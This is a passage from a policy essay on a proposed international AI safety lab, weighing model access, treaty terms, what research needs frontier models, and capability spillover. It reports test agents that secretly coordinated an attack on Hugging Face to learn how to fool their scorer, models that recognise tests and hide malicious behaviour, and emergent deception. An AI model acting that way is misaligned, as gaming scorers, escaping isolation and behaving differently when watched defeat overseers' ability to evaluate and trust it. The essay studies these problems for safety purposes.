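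A four-month delay matters much less for interpretability, because researchers can often spend a year or more developing a method on an older open model. A more serious limitation is that two models with the same test scores may work differently inside, because their developers trained them on different data or by different methods. Researchers who found a reliable sign of deception in an open model would still need white-box access to check for it in a closed one.

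Falling back on open models also creates a new dependence. Alibaba's Qwen is the most downloaded family of models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and Singapore's national AI programme builds on it. A lab that turned to open models to escape decisions made in Washington might rely instead on Chinese companies continuing to publish their weights. If the companies stopped, the lab could keep the models it had, but they would fall further behind the frontier every month.

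### Writing access into a treaty

The simplest arrangement is a voluntary contract between the lab and each developer. The parties can sign one quickly, and a company may offer deeper access if it knows it can withdraw that access later. A contract could also fix details that public promises leave out, such as how many weeks the lab has before a release and who may see its results. But both interruptions in 2026 began with the government, and no contract with the lab would have entitled Anthropic to ignore an export order. RUSI also observes that a company negotiating alone, especially one already in dispute with Washington, has little power to resist even a voluntary request. A standard contract for all developers would make it somewhat easier for each of them to refuse special demands.

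States could instead require developers to give the joint lab access to very large models as a condition of a licence to train or sell them. The EU is already closest to this, and its AI Office could presumably appoint a joint lab as one of its independent experts. But a sales licence would not cover a model that a developer used only internally, and a company caught between a European demand for access and an American ban on granting it would probably keep the model out of Europe. A training licence would cover internal models too, but only the country where the training takes place could easily enforce it.

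A treaty could also require each member state to make its companies grant access, and to exempt the lab and its staff from national export rules. The exemption has become more important since June 2026. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick named the approved organisations in an annex and dropped the licence requirement for them and their foreign employees. A treaty could list the joint lab in the same way, before any dispute arose.

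Governments would almost certainly demand an exception for national security, and a broad one would permit another order like the one in June. The drafters could require a government to give written reasons for any suspension, which would lapse after a few weeks unless other members agreed to extend it. A government that felt seriously threatened might break these rules, but it would at least have to do so openly. The duty would also have to bind the United States, because no other member can compel American companies in the same way or exempt the lab from American law.

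Secure rooms at the developer's site could make all three arrangements more acceptable to companies. The lab's researchers would work on the developer's computers, under supervision, and take away only results that both sides had checked. This would greatly reduce the risk of another leak like LLaMA's. It would not by itself solve the export problem, because American law treats the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A safer design would let researchers submit programs and receive results without ever seeing the weights. The Commerce Department has said that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, so this design should be easier to defend than giving researchers the weights.

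The room also has drawbacks for the lab. A developer that can watch the researchers work will learn which tests they use and could train its next model to pass them. The developer also controls the machines, and a thorough interpretability study of a frontier model would need many of them. The treaty would therefore have to guarantee computing time and storage as well as entry to the building. The allocation that Anthropic promised the US government shows that a company may agree to this, at least with a government that can shut down its product.

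## What safety research can achieve without a frontier model of its own

The best-known argument that safety researchers need frontier models comes from Anthropic, which builds them. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need for safety research on frontier systems as a major reason the company exists. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, since it was beginning to offer its own model, Claude, to customers. But its argument rests on three claims that are specific enough to check.

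1. Some dangerous behaviours may appear only in models close to human ability, so nobody can study them, or prove to others that they exist, using weaker models.
2. Some safety methods need a capable model as a tool.
3. Results from weaker models may not hold for stronger ones, because models change as they grow, sometimes suddenly.

Anthropic accepted that smaller models could conceivably be good enough for this work, but it did not believe that they were.

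The claims concern what researchers must be able to study or use, and they leave open who must own it. *The Checklist*, a later essay on Anthropic's plans, likewise states that the company's safety work depends largely on "access to frontier technology". It then lists dangers, such as a botched training run, that a company faces when it builds that technology itself. A joint lab might get the same access by agreement. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives a fairly good idea of when such access would be enough.

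### Behaviours that appear only in capable models

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code without telling the user could make it hostile or deceptive on subjects unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Later that year Edward Turner and colleagues reproduced it in very small models, so it is not limited to large ones.

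Once a behaviour exists in a small model, many more people can study it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. They could predict how well aligned a model's answer to a test question would be after fine-tuning from the activity that the question produced beforehand. They also looked for a training schedule that taught the narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, and found no strong example. Fine-tuning shifted internal activity in similar directions on the training prompts and on the unrelated test questions, which would fit the idea that one internal change produces both the narrow bad behaviour and the wider misalignment.

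Experiments of this kind require copies of a model from different stages of training, access to its activations and permission to train it repeatedly. Several families of open-weight models offer all three. Researchers using a company's fine-tuning service can train the model but normally cannot see its activations, so a small open model is more useful here than a frontier model with restricted access.

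Researchers who work with large models still have an advantage in discovering new behaviours. Betley's group found the effect in much larger models than Turner's group used, and Turner's group already knew what to look for. A lab confined to small models can explain a behaviour that somebody else has noticed, but it is less likely to be the first to notice one that appears only in highly capable models.

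Models with a few billion parameters could hardly have organised the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so a researcher who had only such models would have had nothing to investigate. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of agents, which it intended to keep isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages and about 700 joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. The attackers seem to have targeted the company mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it.

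Yet outsiders established most of the public account. Two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. To estimate how much they were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and checked whether the agents that had written them appeared in the transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages.

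METR's access improved over successive visits. OpenAI first invited its researchers for two days. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set of 1,196. METR substantially revised its report after each return visit, so an agreement limited to the original two days would have produced a worse account. OpenAI gave all of this access voluntarily in 2026, whereas a treaty that guaranteed access to records would have required it.

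The outside investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either, so OpenAI had no advantage in access to the model. It did have an advantage in deciding what the investigation covered. The parties agreed on seven questions, which did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR was also concerned that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that this concern had affected its decisions during drafting.

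### Capable models as research tools

In 2023, Anthropic gave Constitutional AI and debate as examples of methods that need large models. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles. In debate, models argue opposite sides so that a judge can find the better answer. A weak model cannot criticise or argue well enough for either method to work. But open-weight models keep improving, and a lab can use such a method without a frontier model once an open-weight model is good enough for it.

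Other work benefits from the best model available. METR's investigators had six days and transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. They spent about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, which also had to switch off some of the model's safeguards that interfered with the work. METR thinks an investigation of this size would have been completely infeasible in that time without AI help.

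This was awkward for METR, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident. The agents doing the analysis made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR found no case in which the analysis agents had lied, but could not rule it out. A joint lab investigating a company would do better to use a model that the company didn't make. It could use a rival's model, if the company agreed to let a competitor receive its records. It could also run an open-weight model on its own machines, which would be more private but probably less capable. A lab with its own frontier model would avoid both problems, which is one of the better practical arguments for a development mandate.

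Capable models can also look for new safety methods. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that tried to correct ten known faults in other models, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any results, used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip, and submitted the model to a separate program for scoring. It could then read the other agents' results and try again.

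Chen and colleagues measured success on each test as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score, depending on the fault. For example, a model that improved from 0.40 to 0.85 on a test with a perfect score of 1 would have closed 75 per cent of the gap. The agents could see their scores but not the test questions, and a monitoring program rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model. The researchers also kept one test for each fault secret, and Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods improved results on those tests too.

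On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20 per cent. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The improvements may also have made the models worse in other ways. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a fall of ten percentage points, and scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases.

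Although the researchers did this work in an Anthropic fellowship, the main experiment required nothing that only Anthropic had. Customers can pay to use Opus 4.8, anyone can download the models that the agents trained, and Anthropic has released the software that runs the agents. At the study's estimate of $4 an hour per agent, running five agents for 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, excluding chips. A safety-only lab could repeat the experiment now. It would have to stop if it lost access to the agents, as users of Fable 5 lost access to that model in June, although an open-weight substitute might do some of the work.

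A second experiment in the study came closer to requiring ownership of a frontier model, because it used an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 that outsiders could not have downloaded. The checkpoint had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training, and Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve it. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training examples. The best set closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated test of all ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the released version of Opus 4.8.

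Still, Sonnet only wrote the training data in this experiment, and the winning set had only about 2,400 examples. An outside lab could in principle send a company a file of that size, and the company could train the checkpoint and return the scores without sharing its weights or training methods. But matching Sonnet's search would take more than 50 such rounds, and the company would probably want a reason to spend its engineers' time on them.

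Sonnet 5, the tool in this experiment, was only slightly weaker than the Opus checkpoint it was correcting, scoring 156 on a general index of ability to the checkpoint's 158. The result is encouraging for a lab whose tools are a month or two behind the frontier, but it provides little evidence about a lab whose tools are a year behind.

### Reading what a model does not write

Interpretability provides a stronger case for working close to the frontier. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) presents a way to list words that a model is ready to use at a given moment, whether or not it writes them. Gurnee and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

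A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers, or state, for every token. The final state determines the next word. To learn what a state in a middle layer contributes, the researchers calculate how a tiny change in it would affect the final states for that token and every later one. They repeat this over a thousand texts and take the average:

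J = average of ∂(final state) ÷ ∂(state at the middle layer)

Each layer has its own J, which is a table of numbers. Multiplying a middle state by J estimates that state's usual effect on the final state, and the model's own output step turns the result into a ranked list of words. The researchers averaged over many different texts to find the words a state generally makes more likely, since it may lead to a word in one text by accident. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for such a table.

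Some of the words it found are involved in the model's reasoning. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, describes an experiment in which researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with "French" while it read a Spanish text. When asked for the country's currency before the euro, the model answered with the franc instead of the peseta, but it still wrote in Spanish when it continued the text. Removing the strongest of these representations left the model fluent but much worse at tasks that required several steps of reasoning.

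The most important results for a safety lab came from tests of harmful behaviour. The lens sometimes produced words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model was taking a test, a sign that the model had recognised the situation as artificial. When the researchers removed the corresponding representations, the model could show new malicious behaviour. An evaluator with black-box access would have seen only the good behaviour and might have reported that the model was safe. In a model that the researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens produced "secretly" and "trick".

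The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. The researchers compare the representations it finds to a theory of human consciousness, and this comparison has attracted more debate than the safety results. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* concludes that the method is finding something significant that will help make models safer, whether or not the comparison holds.

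Other researchers quickly applied the lens to models they could download. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the inside of AI models, supported it on 12 open-weight models within days. In the external commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reports a partial replication on an open-weight model. For *JLence*, an informal reproduction, one programmer wrote the code from the published description and ran it on a single Apple computer with models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters.

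A lab without a frontier model could therefore have invented this method, and can certainly improve it. Even the parts of the study that involved training do not require owning the model. Gurnee and colleagues compared Claude before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and several open-weight developers publish both versions of their models. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles whenever somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect, and its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted. This experiment requires permission to fine-tune, which comes with any open-weight model.

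To learn whether this year's best closed model recognises a test, however, the lab needs white-box access to it, including the ability to calculate how changes in one layer affect later ones. Submitting programs to run on the developer's machines would be enough, but would make it harder to explore freely. Anthropic's researchers can try a half-formed idea on Claude the same afternoon, while a visitor may have to explain in advance what a program is for. METR's investigators learned what data to request only after studying what they first received, and interpretability researchers would probably have the same experience.

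### Whether results carry over to larger models

The third of Anthropic's 2023 claims is the hardest to test, because a direct test requires running the same experiment on small and large models. For each of the ten faults, Chen and colleagues took the best method that the agents had developed on a small model and applied it to another model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The improvement held up on the secret tests in every case. This is good evidence, but only for a modest increase in size. The small models had 2 to 7 billion parameters, so the larger ones had at most about 33 billion.

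The agents also found fixes on models of 32 and 72 billion parameters and on the Opus 4.8 checkpoint. The search therefore works on larger models, but this is little evidence of whether fixes found on small models transfer, because the agents developed these fixes on the larger models. In a failure unrelated to model size, the agents tried to improve performance on a single test, and the resulting methods did not help on others. The agents needed several different tests of the same fault to find a general fix.

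Research on training data is harder to extend, because researchers have to train each model from scratch. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving dangerous biology out of a model's training data prevents someone from teaching it to the model later. This matters for open-weight models, because users can undo most safeguards with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The researchers came from the non-profit EleutherAI, Britain's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, none of which builds frontier models.

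Researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on unfiltered data. For another, a filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of words associated with dangerous biology, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A less strict version used a small language model to check the documents flagged in the last stage of training and keep those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training.

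Each question on the standard test has four possible answers, and the researchers found that always choosing the longest one gave a score of 46 per cent. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. On the remaining questions, the filtered models did much worse than the ordinary model, with no apparent loss in their other abilities. The filtered models also resisted an attack of 10,000 fine-tuning steps on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times what the best existing safeguards withstood.

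The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt, as it could if the model had a search tool. An older safeguard called circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped prevent this. But an attacker who combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt defeated every defence in the study.

A 6.9-billion-parameter model is a limited substitute for the more capable systems that worry governments. It could not guide anyone through making a weapon, so O'Brien and colleagues tested its factual knowledge. A much more capable model might work out some of the facts filtered out of its training data from the ordinary biology and chemistry it had read. Experiments on a small model cannot settle whether it would, and the companies with larger models have not settled the question publicly. O'Brien and colleagues note that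 several frontier developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but none has given precise details of what it removed or how it judged the results.

In the same study, O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biology to their training data, because an earlier proof of concept at Anthropic had succeeded with training on synthetic documents. They expected this to work even better than filtering. It brought no convincing benefit, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the documents were too inconsistent to create a coherent false belief and that they helped the models guess at multiple-choice questions. Their experiment differed from Anthropic's in its documents and tests as well as its scale, so the failure can't be attributed to model size alone. The result shows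 why a joint lab would need money to repeat experiments under new conditions, including experiments that seem to have worked.

Emergent misalignment appears in models of very different sizes, but Zhang and colleagues describe the damage as uneven across test questions and find that it depends partly on the model's state before fine-tuning. A small model may therefore show researchers that a problem exists, but not how severe it will be in another model or which subjects it will affect.

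A lab that owns a frontier model can test that model directly instead of a smaller one, but its tests still differ from real use. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic reported that its audits before release had not detected such severe misalignment, even though it had the weights and training records and could test at full scale. It has since added tests, including a hacking task with no permitted solution. An outside lab could have proposed such a test without owning a frontier model, and METR's finding about the impossible tasks at OpenAI would have been a good reason to propose it.

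### Control of training and new frontier models

Some research requires more than inspecting a finished model. After the Hugging Face incident, METR called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedy would address the cause, according to The Decoder. Investigators could look for possible causes in training records and checkpoints. To be confident of one, they would have to retrain the model from an earlier checkpoint with the suspected part of the training changed, and see whether the behaviour still appeared.

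Even with full control of its own models, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of their behaviour. It suspects, with some evidence, that changes to its training exercises have since made the problem less common. Chen and colleagues also left open whether their fixes would still work after extensive further training on other tasks, which a developer would normally do next. A company could run such experiments for a joint lab, as long as the lab could specify what changed between runs and see all the results. A treaty that promised only access to models would not cover such experiments.

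A few questions require a new frontier model. For example, to measure the effect of filtering training data at full scale, researchers would need two frontier models that differ only in that data. With white-box access to a company's filtered model, a joint lab could study what information the model contains, but it would have no unfiltered version to compare it with. A lab with a development mandate could train both, though it would hesitate to pay for two such similar models. A cheaper approach is to train pairs of smaller models at increasing sizes and see whether the effect grows or shrinks. A safety-only lab could do this too, up to the size its mandate allowed.

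The first of the 2023 claims also partly holds here. If a dangerous behaviour appears only in models more capable than present ones, nobody can observe it until someone builds such a model. Researchers can sometimes imitate the situation in advance, as Anthropic's experiments with weak teachers and stronger students do for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. Such experiments can show whether a method is promising, but they will not include behaviours that nobody has thought of.

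The table lists the minimum that each kind of research requires. Control of training means the power to decide how a model is trained, which a lab could have by agreement with the model's owner.

| Research | Least it requires | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, and the design of tests and reporting standards | No model | Somebody must still try the tests on real models |
| Explaining a known behaviour, such as emergent misalignment | Open weights | The effect may be stronger or weaker in other models |
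| Inventing interpretability methods | Open weights | Closed models may work differently inside |
| Studying the effect of training data in small models | Open weights, or small models that the lab trains itself | Small models lack the most dangerous abilities |
| Using the best AI agents to search for fixes to known faults | Access to a frontier model as a tool, plus open weights to train | The search covers only faults that have good tests |
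| Measuring a new model's abilities and testing its safeguards | Access to a frontier model, with and without safeguards | The model may behave differently when it recognises a test |
| Checking whether a frontier model recognises a test | White-box access to a frontier model | The lens misses concepts longer than one token |
| Reconstructing an incident | Access to the developer's records, and to a capable model for analysing them | The developer may control the scope and the published report |
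| Tracing a behaviour to part of the training, or checking that a fix survives further training | Control of the model's training | There may be no single cause |
| Comparing filtered and unfiltered training at full scale | A new frontier model, and a second for comparison | Few labs could afford both |
| Observing behaviours beyond the ability of present models | A new frontier model | Building it may create the danger under study |

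## Safety research that also makes AI more capable

Safety research can also increase general AI capability, an effect called capability spillover. If a joint lab publishes a method that makes models both safer and more useful, companies can use it to build stronger products, even if the lab's mandate forbids it from training frontier models itself. This is most awkward for a safety-only lab, since its founders will probably have chosen that mandate partly to avoid speeding up development.

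### How safety work spills over

The best-documented case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. GPT-3 had learned only to predict how a text continues, so it might respond to a question with more questions. To correct this, developers first fine-tune the model on good answers written by people. People then rank several of its answers to the same prompt, and a second model learns to predict their rankings. Finally, developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly.

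*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) presented training on human feedback as progress on alignment, because the trained models did more of what their users intended. The method was also a large commercial improvement. Raters preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, although the smaller model needs less than 1 per cent of the computing for each token.

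When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred the new model to GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples. Some of the gain therefore came from making existing abilities easier to use, but a customer who gets a better answer from a cheaper model has little reason to care whether its abilities are new or just easier to use.

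Interpretability could also help developers by suggesting what to change in a model's design. Researchers who applied the Jacobian lens to Claude found internal representations that it needs for multi-step reasoning, and an engineer might try to train the next model to use them more. If that worked, the model would be more capable, but the experiment did not demonstrate such a gain, and there is much less evidence for this kind of spillover than for spillover from RLHF. Companies have good reason to keep such improvements secret, so a lack of published cases would be only weak evidence that they don't exist.

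A safety test can also give developers a new target. GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its designers hoped it would help researchers study scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work people do not fully understand. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that GPQA scores mainly reflect general ability. It argues that many methods developed with such tests were ordinary capability research labelled as safety research, aimed at improving answers to mathematical and other questions.

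### Do safety tests measure safety?

Ren and colleagues wanted to know how common this problem was. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. They then used a standard technique, principal component analysis, to find the weighting of the tests that best separated the models:

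capability score = w₁ × (score on test 1) + … + w₁₂ × (score on test 12)

This single number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' results. For each safety test, the researchers ranked the models by capability score and by safety score, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

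Scores on ETHICS, a test of whether models recognise everyday moral norms, had a correlation of 0.82 with general ability. The correlation was 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Both figures are higher than the average correlation among the general-ability tests themselves, 0.675. The correlation was −0.67 for a test of sycophancy and −0.88 for one on which knowledge useful for biological weapons counts as unsafe, meaning that more capable models tended to flatter users more and know more dangerous biology.

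About half of the safety tests were closely tied to general ability. A company can therefore train a larger model, score higher on those tests, and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

Sometimes the fault lies in how researchers calculate the score. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure for which lower is better, adds two quantities together:

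Brier score = average of (share correct − stated confidence)² + average of (share correct × (1 − share correct))

The Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose one model is always 70 per cent confident and is right 70 per cent of the time, while another is always 95 per cent confident and is right 95 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.21 and the second about 0.05. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.955 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that used only the calibration error.

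These correlations are only indirect evidence of spillover. They show that capable models tend to do well on a test, but they don't show that work on the test makes models more capable. If funders judge a lab by such a test, though, the easiest way for the lab to raise its score is to make its models more capable. To measure the spillover from a particular method, researchers have to apply the method and see what changes.

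The study also left out interpretability and hidden faults, which had no well-established tests, and its models date from 2024 or earlier. The results may change as models improve. For example, a set of trick questions about language once exposed a distinct weakness, but scores on it now mostly reflect general ability. A low correlation with general ability does not make a test a good measure of safety, since the test could be unrelated to both.

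A further difficulty, found in later work, is that models can recognise a test, as Claude did in the Jacobian lens experiments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw this in another Anthropic model and concluded that its own tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. A more capable model may therefore score better on safety because it is better at noticing the test, and a correlation between capability and safety scores would not reveal this on its own.

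Two recent experiments measured more directly how safety methods affect ability, and neither showed a gain comparable to RLHF's. The automated researchers' fixes made models worse at following instructions, and the data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* apparently left other abilities unchanged.

### What rivals could study together

In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without permission. The locks reduced a danger to both countries and were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to examine which AI safety research rival states could share.

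They consider four risks. Joint research might advance the capability frontier for everyone, or it might help one rival catch up with another. It might also expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's computer networks. Finally, a partner might use the project to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. They rated four areas of work against these risks:

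| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

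Verification means checking claims about an AI system, such as how much compute a developer used to train it. Protocols formalize existing practice in an agreed way, such as through a common definition of an AI incident. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that these two areas may be particularly suitable for cooperation between rivals, though they do not advise against cooperation on the others.

Evaluations carry more risk partly because a rival can reuse their techniques, and national institutes are cautious about sharing evaluations for the same reason. One such technique, telling a model to "think step by step", greatly improves results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress towards it.

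The infrastructure ratings matter most to the founders of a joint lab because the infrastructure category includes a shared research cluster. A member could use the cluster's chips to build something harmful, but the members could also notice a rival's progress more easily on a shared cluster than on a secret one.

All of these ratings are judgements, not measurements. The study also does not rate alignment or interpretability research, which would take up much of a safety-only lab's time. It gives the lab's founders a good list of topics to start with, but little guidance on which safety research is most likely to make AI more capable, as RLHF did.

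*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the first edition of the agenda, takes a similar view. It came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from leading American companies and Chinese institutes. It describes "areas of mutual interest", in which developers would benefit from sharing findings even with competitors, much as Boeing and Airbus share information about aviation safety. Its examples include verification, risk-management standards, some evaluations, and thresholds for unacceptable risk. A country that discovered a new system's potential for criminal misuse might also want to warn other countries, but methods for bringing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share.

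This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the agenda cites Bucknall and colleagues, and Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann, who co-wrote that paper, also helped prepare the agenda. The 2026 edition also makes an exception for sensitive intellectual property. Companies may regard their training methods and the internal workings of their models as trade secrets, so the exception could cover much of what a joint lab would like to study.

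### Whether spillover defeats the purpose

Critics of a safety-only mandate can argue that faster frontier development cancels out the benefits of safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with systems at any given level of ability, because new systems replace old ones twice as quickly.

The same reasoning gives a rough test for smaller effects. If a published method lets companies advance 5 per cent faster, safety researchers have about 5 per cent less time at each level of capability, so they must be 5 per cent more productive to do the same work. The method is worth publishing if it raises their productivity by more than that. The calculation applies only to research that depends on the newest models, since theorists and people who study older models lose less.

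The lab's small budget does little to prevent its safety research from making AI more capable. RLHF made a small model more attractive to users than one with over a hundred times as many parameters, so a good idea can be worth far more than it cost to find. The lab might also release tools that speed up all kinds of research, such as software for running automated researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automation may accelerate safety less than capabilities, because progress on safety is harder to measure.

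Researchers who study how new abilities emerge as models grow can forecast them and warn governments, but one respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025) worried that this research could also advance AI enough to offset the benefit to safety.

The usual reply is that companies already work hard on anything that improves their products. OpenAI developed RLHF for its own models and sold the results, so a joint lab that published the method first would only have made it available a little sooner. A company that would have found a method six months later gains at most six months from reading about it. But publication also helps weaker developers, who could gain much more because they might not have found the method for years.

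Nobody has a reliable figure for how much safety research speeds up capability on average. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a mathematical study of how to divide computing power between safety and other uses, includes scenarios in which extra safety research has this effect. The value it uses for the strength of the effect, 0.2, is an assumption.

On the present evidence, spillover is a good reason to avoid or restrict some projects, but not to reject the whole safety mandate. RLHF is one very large case of spillover, but it was produced by a company with its own commercial reasons. Data filtering, verification and tests of dangerous knowledge seem much less useful to competitors. A lab with a development mandate would add to capability on purpose, so critics who worry about spillover should worry about it more, unless it had a monopoly or could slow everyone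 else down.

Better evidence on individual methods would not be hard to collect. Researchers could train two copies of a model with the same compute, using the lab's method on only one, and compare their scores for safety and general ability. If the method improved general ability as much as doubling the compute would, the spillover would be serious.

It is harder to establish what companies would have done without the lab. Their training records would show whether they already had the lab's method, when they adopted it and what they used it for. The critics would be right if companies regularly used the lab's results to build stronger models well before they would have found the same methods themselves. If companies adopted the results late, or mainly for safeguards, the drawback of a safety-only lab would be small.

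### What a lab could do about it

Choosing topics carefully is the easiest remedy. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which safety tests correlate with general ability, so they recommend that the designers of every new safety test measure and report that correlation. A lab could use those figures to favour work on jailbreaks, sycophancy and dangerous knowledge, and could also work on verification, a topic from Bucknall's list.

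Some important safety problems, including scalable oversight, are closely tied to capability. Ren and colleagues argue that such problems should shrink as models improve, so safety researchers can leave them alone. That may be true of the faults that current tests measure, but it is risky to assume about systems whose work people can no longer check. The 2026 agenda gives high priority to verifying the AI systems that supervise other AI, because developers already use such supervisors. A lab that avoided every topic highly correlated with capability would have to leave this work to the companies.

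Reviewing papers before publication would let the lab study a wide range of topics. A committee could publish a result, delay it, or limit who sees it. Reviewers would easily have recognised the commercial value of RLHF, since the paper reported what raters preferred. Their decision would still have been difficult, because withholding the paper would have denied other developers a way to make their models follow instructions.

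Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Other researchers tested the Jacobian lens on open-weight models within days of its publication, which they could not have done if a committee had held the paper back for a year. Some good scientists would refuse to work under such rules. Member governments would also have a reason to misuse the review, because one that persuaded the committee to delay a paper could pass its contents to its own companies in the meantime. Publishing every delayed paper after a fixed period, unless a large majority of members objected, would limit this abuse but would also limit the protection that delay provides.

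The lab could release many results selectively. It could publish its protocols, verification tools and general findings, share detailed test results with member governments and the developer concerned, and restrict techniques for drawing out dangerous abilities to a few cleared staff. The Singapore Consensus describes an ideal testing arrangement in which evaluators cannot see the model's weights and the developer cannot see exactly which tests the evaluators run.

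The Open Skies Treaty is a useful precedent because it limits the detail available to everybody. Its members may fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A joint lab could similarly report that a model had crossed a danger threshold without describing the prompts that brought out the ability. Governments without clearance to see those prompts would have to trust a result they could not reproduce. The members least likely to receive clearance, such as China in a lab led by American allies, would also be the least likely to trust the result.

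Separating teams helps mainly with testing. If the people who train models never see the test questions, they cannot train directly on them, and a good score stays informative for longer. A lab with a development mandate would need this separation most, because its engineers would be under pressure to produce good results. It could also separate interpretability researchers from the people who design new models, but it would lose the close contact between them, which is one of the main reasons to give a joint lab its own frontier model.

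## How draft treaties and charters draw the line

A joint lab's founding text has to determine which research its researchers may begin, because publication rules take effect only once they have found something. Drafters can do this by stating the lab's purpose, capping the compute it uses, listing forbidden research, banning systems with certain abilities, or reserving some work for a single body. Most published drafts combine several of these methods.

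### Five ways to write the limit

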